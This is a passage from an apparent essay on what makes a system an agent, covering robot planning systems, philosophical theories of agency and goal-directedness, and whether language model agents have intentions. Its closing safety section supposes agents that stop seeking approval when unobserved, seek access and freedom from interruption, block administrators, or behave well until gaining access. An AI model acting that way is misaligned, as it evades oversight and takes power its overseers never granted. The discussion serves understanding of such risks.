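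These results seem to conflict with agents' ability to complete a day's work. One reason is that the study used four models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which was well behind the best models by then, and success varied more between models than between methods. Another is that agents can usually recover from mistakes when working with software. In the booking example, the agent tried to run a function before installing the library, received an error message and added a step to its list. Under the rules of this test, that attempt would have ended the task.

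### Robots that plan and react

A robot has to keep track of a long task while adjusting its grip from moment to moment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* describes a system, announced in November 2026, that divides this work between two models. An "embodied reasoning" model makes multi-step plans, and an action model turns camera images and an instruction in words into movements of the robot's arms, hands or whole body.

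In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) describe a planning model that uses the action model as a tool, much as a coding agent uses a program that runs tests. The planning model gives the action model a step to carry out, monitors the video, and decides when to move on or try again. It can also plan the next step while the robot is still moving, so the robot doesn't have to stop and wait.

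The action model is reactive because it responds to what the cameras show, as Herbert's arm responded to a can. But it also takes an instruction as input, so it is more than a stimulus-response mapping. The planning model supplies that instruction and holds the remaining steps for later.

The arrangement closely resembles a TOTE, in which the planning model tests and the action model operates. It therefore depends on the planning model's ability to tell when a step is complete. When Google DeepMind divided progress on a task into five equal bands, the model chose the right band 57% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was better at finding the moment when something happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee, which it did in 91% of cases with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a jug pours 50 millilitres a second, that error means about 48 millilitres too much or too little.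 The excess would be enough to make a small cup overflow, but the same delay would hardly matter when screwing in a light bulb.

The system has also worked in factories. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Humanoid robots took loose parts from containers and arranged them in trays in the order each car required. They corrected some errors without human help and succeeded 96% of the time.

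How good that is depends on whether the figure applies to single parts or to whole trays of ten. If it applies to single parts, and errors are independent, a robot would fill a tray correctly only about 66% of the time. If it applies to whole trays, the robot must get each part right about 99.6% of the time. The car determined the order of the parts, so the trial tested how well the robots followed a sequence more than how well they could devise one.

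## Does a system have to plan to be an agent?

Engineers call a program an agent if it can carry out a task by itself, whether or not it plans. Philosophers use the word for anything that acts, rather than merely moves as a glacier does, but they disagree about what acting requires. Some count *E. coli* as an agent, though it has no plans, but deny that a language model is one even when it writes a plan and follows it. Four cases show these differences: a bacterium, a thermostat, a chess program that searches many moves ahead using rules its programmers wrote, and a language model agent.

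### Agency without planning

Tyler Burge's *Primitive Agency and Natural Norms* (2009) defends one of the least demanding views of agency. For Burge, an organism acts when it behaves in a coordinated way as a whole and this behaviour serves its needs. A single-celled paramecium that swims by beating its tiny hairs is acting, even if nothing inside it represents its surroundings. A heartbeat also serves the organism's needs, but it is not an action because only one part of the organism produces it. On this view, *E. coli* swimming probably counts as action too. Burge was writing about living things, so his account does not cover machines.

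Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets a stricter condition for agency than Burge does, but does not require planning. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour is action when an internal state produces it because of something the system has learned. A bird that tries some red pellets and likes them comes to peck whenever its visual system detects more of them. On this theory, the pecking is action. A thermostat also has an internal state that tracks its surroundings and triggers a response, but the response is not action because the thermostat's designers built in the connection.

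Butlin objects that Dretske's theory counts image classifiers as agents. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, learned from labelled pictures to answer "panda" when its internal activity matched pictures of pandas. That meets Dretske's conditions, but AlexNet doesn't pursue a goal. It was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input, and its answers didn't affect which picture came next.

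In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, and its output affects what it meets next. Butlin's example is DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. It estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward it can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it adjusts this estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

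Here *R* is the reward the network has just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose one action earns 2 points with no more to follow, while another earns no points itself but allows the next action to earn 10. If γ is 0.9, the estimate for the second action rises towards 9, and the network comes to prefer it. The network has learned to select an action because of what it makes possible later. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and argues that a system is an agent if it has learned its behaviour through a process with this sensitivity.

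Planning is neither necessary nor sufficient for agency in this sense. DQN counts as an agent even though it compares stored values without looking ahead. Lind's simulated ravens, which learned in much the same way, would also count. A program that works out the best moves from a model its programmers supplied does plan, but it is not an agent because it has learned nothing. This rules out the chess program but not AlphaZero, which learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself.

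The emphasis on history has odd results. Butlin denies that a second network trained by supervised learning to copy everything DQN does would be an agent, even if the two behaved identically. He also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. These distinctions are hard to defend if the word "agent" is meant to help predict behaviour. They make more sense if it is meant to help explain behaviour, since DQN makes its moves because such moves raised its score, while the copy makes them because DQN did.

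By the same reasoning, a language model that has only learned to predict the next word is not an agent, because its guesses in training don't affect the text that follows. Butlin adds that such a model might learn to consider possible later words, but that this would not be agency if it only helped the model predict the next one. A model could therefore plan a rhyme without being an agent. Developers now also train many models by reinforcement on whole tasks, where each action changes what the model sees next, and these models have a much better claim to being agents.

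### Agency by degrees

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, allows for a higher form of agency. He argues that systems which use a model of their surroundings to search through possible future actions and their outcomes can reasonably be described as acting for reasons. If such a system moves towards a door because its model predicts food on the other side, that prediction counts in favour of the move, given the system's goal.

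Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, replies that this is only goal-directed control, as in the rats that stopped pressing for a pellet they no longer wanted. The human brain constantly calculates the results of possible arm movements, but people don't notice these calculations and can't reflect on them, so they are hardly people's reasons for acting. Dung suggests that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and accept or reject them. He leaves open whether there are less sophisticated ways to act for reasons. The two philosophers agree about what forward search does, so much of their dispute is about how much the word "reason" implies.

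Dung doesn't make acting for reasons a condition of agency. It is one of five dimensions on which a system can score high or low:

- **Goal-directedness:** the system seeks or maintains certain states in many different situations.
- **Autonomy:** it starts its own behaviour and, at higher levels, relies on learning more than on built-in knowledge.
- **Efficacy:** it affects the world without someone else's help.
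- **Planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, using what it has learned about instrumental value.
- **Intentionality:** it acts for reasons.

A system needs only a minimal degree of goal-directedness to be an agent. A bacterium has some goal-directedness, autonomy and efficacy, but it doesn't plan. Dung rates ChatGPT, as it was when he wrote, as having no autonomy because it waits for a prompt, and no efficacy because it only produces text. A language model agent has more of both, because one instruction can start hundreds of steps and its tools can change files or move a robot's arm.

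Dung follows Butlin in requiring learning, so the chess program scores zero for planning, even though it may search twenty moves ahead. That is a strange result for a measure of planning. Dung argues that planning contributes to agency only if the system has some flexibility, and that a program that can't learn what leads to what has too little. But the program can find a good reply to a position no one has ever seen, which is surely another kind of flexibility.

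Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, also describe agency as a profile of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. These capacities support one another. For example, an agent that expects a result can notice when something else happens and learn from the difference.

Chai and Railton allow a system with limited abilities to count as an agent. A sponge larva can't plan, but it swims towards light, avoids immediate threats and finds a place to settle on a reef. A robot vacuum cleaner learns a map of a room and starts up when it detects dust. Chai and Railton see little reason to deny that either is an agent. A light switch that responds to motion has only the most basic form of agency, because it sets off a fixed response. They say current AI agents can form plans and subgoals,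 but people still set most of these agents' final goals.

Neither account gives a score at which agency becomes substantial. Dung gives a rule for comparisons, under which one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By that rule, neither the bacterium nor the chess program has more agency than the other, because the bacterium is more autonomous and affects the physical world directly, while the program compares possible moves by where they lead. This comparison is more informative than a yes or no, but a legislator who wanted to regulate "AI agents" would still have to choose a threshold.

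### Goals that help an observer predict

Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as a rational agent is a good way to predict what it does. For example, people find it easier to predict a chess program by assuming that it wants to capture the queen than by tracing its code. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, point out that treating the system as an agent must also explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact. A thermostat does not easily meet this condition, because "the heating comes on below 20 degrees" already predicts everything it does.

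Laurent Orseau and his colleagues turned this idea into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They compared two descriptions of a system. A "device" follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an "agent" chooses whatever best serves some goal. Given observed behaviour *B*, the probability that the system is an agent is

*P*(agent | *B*) = *P*(*B* | agent) *P*(agent) / [*P*(*B* | agent) *P*(agent) + *P*(*B* | device) *P*(device)]

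Suppose an observer thinks a mouse is equally likely to be an agent or a device, then watches it make ten moves. If each move has a probability of 0.9 under the agent description and 0.5 under the device description, the ten moves together are about 357 times as likely under the agent description. The observer should then be 99.7% sure that the mouse is an agent. For a thermostat, the two descriptions predict behavior equally well, so watching it doesn't change the odds.

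Matt MacDermott and his colleagues proposed a different measure in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). According to Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, it defines behaviour as goal-directed to the extent that one can predict it well by assuming that it optimises a particular goal. Random choices score lowest, and uniquely best choices score highest. In a simple case, a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese with probability *p*, which is at least one half. Its score in bits is

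1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

MacDermott's measure is 0 if the system chooses at random, about 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese three times out of four, and 1 if it always does. A thermostat that always switches on and off correctly also scores 1. *E. coli* would score close to zero on each choice between running and tumbling, because its direction only slightly affects when it tumbles. The measure therefore ranks the thermostat above the bacterium. It compares the goal with random behaviour, whereas Orseau's method compares it with the best simple rule.

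Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their examples concern goals the animal can't affect. If a maze has no cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese looks the same as one that doesn't. MacDermott's measure gives zero here, which seems harmless if zero means only that the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal.

Their objection about how to describe the goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow, or relief from hunger. All four goals can predict the same run. An experimenter can separate some of them by putting a yellow sponge in the maze or feeding the mouse first, much as devaluation separates a wish for pellets from a habit of pressing. But she can always describe the goal more finely than her experiments have tested. A second mouse adds to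 the difficulty, because if each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, the calculation can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside the system does not help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained a probe to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than guessing. This is weak evidence about agents, because the networks only sorted points into groups and had no environment to act in. The Sokoban experiments, in which editing a network's plans changed its moves, are better evidence.

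The critique does show that a score for goal-directedness depends on which goals the researcher considered. That doesn't make the score arbitrary, because two researchers who test the same goals on the same behaviour should get the same number. Dung, whose lowest level of goal-directedness draws on Dennett, likewise holds that the patterns are really there in the behaviour, even though an observer must adopt a certain point of view to see them.

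### Agents that make their own norms

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) set three conditions for agency that exclude nearly every machine. An agent must produce and maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings. It must have norms of its own, so that some things are good or bad for it. It must also regulate its exchanges with its surroundings according to those norms, so that it is the source of what it does.

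A bacterium meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes the membrane that separates it from the water, along with the chemicals that keep the metabolism going. Sugar is good for it and poison is bad because of how they affect this process, and it swims toward sugar and away from poison. The third condition distinguishes acting from benefiting. A patient benefits when a nurse turns them over in bed, but they have not acted.

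Human goals extend well beyond metabolism, so Barandiaran and Almendros add a second way to meet the conditions. A person's habits sustain one another and make up an identity, which also has norms. One of their examples is their own effort to write well about language models, which matters to someone who thinks of himself as a philosopher.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that ChatGPT meets none of the conditions fully. People build and maintain it, and its training targets come from outside. It responds to prompts, and answering badly doesn't threaten its existence. Memory, tools and planning methods bring it closer to meeting the third condition, because they let its earlier output shape what it does next. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his aims. The hero is plainly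 an agent, so needing such aids doesn't rule out agency, but he also has a life that can go well or badly for him.

Some of their evidence is open to question. They cite ChatGPT's failure to notice its mistakes unless someone asks, but a coding agent can read a failed test and correct its work unprompted. They could answer that the user wanted the tests to pass and that nothing is at stake for the agent. The disagreement would then be about whose goal it is, not how well the system pursues it. An employee can also spend all day on a goal that someone else set, but unlike the coding agent, she has goals of her own, such as earning a living, that give her a reason to adopt her employer's.

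Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that language models easily count as agents for anyone who thinks of the mind as information processing. A model can infer from a forecast of rain that someone should take an umbrella, and on that view it matters little that the model can't pick one up. Their argument therefore depends on accepting that agency belongs first of all to living things.

### Where the views disagree

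Applied to the four cases, the views give these results:

| View | Bacterium | Thermostat | Chess program | Language model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burge | agent | not covered | not covered | not covered |
| Butlin | probably not, because it inherits its response | not an agent | not an agent, unless it learned from play | agent, if it learned from the results of its actions |
| Dung | some agency, without planning | very little at most | goal-directed, but no credit for planning | some agency on at least four dimensions |
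| Chai and Railton | low profile | close to a light switch | strong on decisions and planning, weak on learning | high profile, with goals mostly set by people |
| Dennett | agent | barely, if at all | agent | agent |
| MacDermott and colleagues | score near zero | highest score | high score | depends on how steadily it pursues the goal |
| Barandiaran and Almendros | agent | not an agent | not an agent | not an agent |

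None of these views requires an agent to plan, and neither does Tomasello, who counts lizards as agents although they decide only whether to act. Opinion is most divided on the bacterium and the language model agent because the bacterium keeps itself alive but can't pursue a distant goal, while the language model agent can work towards a distant goal but has no life to maintain.

Perrier and Bennett (2025) caution in *Position* that people who call a language model system an agent tend to assume it has coherent goals and will keep them in new circumstances, when it can instead inherit the unpredictability of the underlying model. The experiments on goal drift support this for some models, although the best ones kept to their goals much more steadily.

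### Do language model agents have intentions?

Planning matters more to whether a system has intentions than to whether it is an agent. In Bratman's theory, an intention is a commitment to a plan, so a bacterium can't have intentions even if it is an agent.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language model agents have beliefs and desires on most leading theories. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose characters run on a language model. Each character has a written biography and goals, and a program stores the character's observations in memory. The model uses the important memories to write a plan for the next day, which the character can revise as things happen. One character, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they wanted to do there, and included their suggestions.

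If desiring something means being disposed to bring it about, given one's beliefs, this character seems to desire a party. An observer would also struggle to explain its conversations without mentioning the party. The goal is a sentence in the character's memory that affects what it does, so it fits theories that treat desires as internal representations. On theories that tie desire to conscious pleasure, the character has this desire only if it can feel pleasure.

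In a 2024 reply, Butlin accepts that the characters are agents and represent their goals, but denies that these goals are desires, according to *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne Université. He uses Warren Quinn's example of a man whose mental state makes him turn on every radio he finds, although he sees no point in it and it is unconnected to anything else he cares about. This state drives him towards an outcome, but it seems wrong to say that he has a reason to turn on radios.

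Butlin therefore adds two requirements. The system must use the goal in reasoning about what to do, and it must acquire and revise its goals in ways that tend to make them fit together. For example, a person who keeps failing at something may stop wanting it. The characters in Smallville fail the second requirement, since their designers gave them fixed goals and they reflect only on their memories. Whether they meet the first depends on what the model learned in training. It may have learned to reason about how to reach a goal, or only to continue the text like a story about someone with that goal.

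This reply doesn't rule out intentions, because people often intend things they don't desire. A clerk can intend to file a report that her manager asked for without caring about it. To intend this, she needs a plan that she keeps to and that shapes her later choices. The party planner partly meets this condition, though the example doesn't show how firmly it would keep to its plan if something more attractive came up.

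Iwan Williams, a philosopher in Copenhagen, compares two kinds of representation in language models with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions (PhilPeople, *Iwan Williams*). He finds that the representations resemble intentions in many respects but differ from human ones in important ways. The features he considers include directive function and planning (AITEC Philosophy Podcast, *#26 Iwan Williams*). A representation has a directive function if its role is to bring something about, rather than to record how things are. The "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a plausible case, but it lasted for only one line of verse, so it shows little of the stability that Bratman describes.

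Williams has also written with Rajcic, Søgaard and others about whether AI models can be artists. They distinguish three kinds of intention that an artist might need and cite evidence that all three may arise in at least some models. Two of them deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but the two claims are compatible if there can be good evidence for an intention without an objective score.

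Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both the model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. Francis Rhys Ward and his colleagues concentrate on behaviour. They use a mathematical model of causes and decisions to define intention by an agent's reasons for its choice. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to make the same choice had that outcome been certain anyway. The dental patient who expects pain intends the repair, because she would stay at home if her tooth were going to heal by itself. She doesn't intend the pain, because she would still go if it were going to come whatever she did. By this test, the agent in the key-and-door experiment mostly intended to get through the door rather than to have the key, because it usually left the key alone once the door was gone.

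In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that looking inside a model for beliefs, desires or intentions is too fragile unless behaviour guides the search. Behaviour alone isn't enough, since Block's lookup table could pass Ward's test. Researchers therefore need both internal and behavioural evidence, as they had in the Sokoban experiments.

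### Why the distinction matters for AI safety

AI safety writers such as Richard Ngo and Adam Shimi are interested in how a system will behave in situations its training did not cover. For that purpose, a distinction like that between goal-directed and habitual control is more useful than the word "agent". Suppose a coding agent has learned to ask for approval before it deletes files. If it asks out of habit, it should keep asking as long as the situation looks familiar. If it asks only because approval gets its work accepted, it may stop once it works out that nobody is checking.

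A habit usually just fails when it is blocked, but a goal-directed system may find another route, possibly one its developers never considered. Planning makes this more serious, because money, computer access and freedom from interruption are useful subgoals for many long tasks. Rajcic and Søgaard mention the case of a model that tries to prevent people from gaining administrator access to the server it runs on. A system without plans could do some damage there by accident, but one with a plan could also behave well until it had the access it needed.
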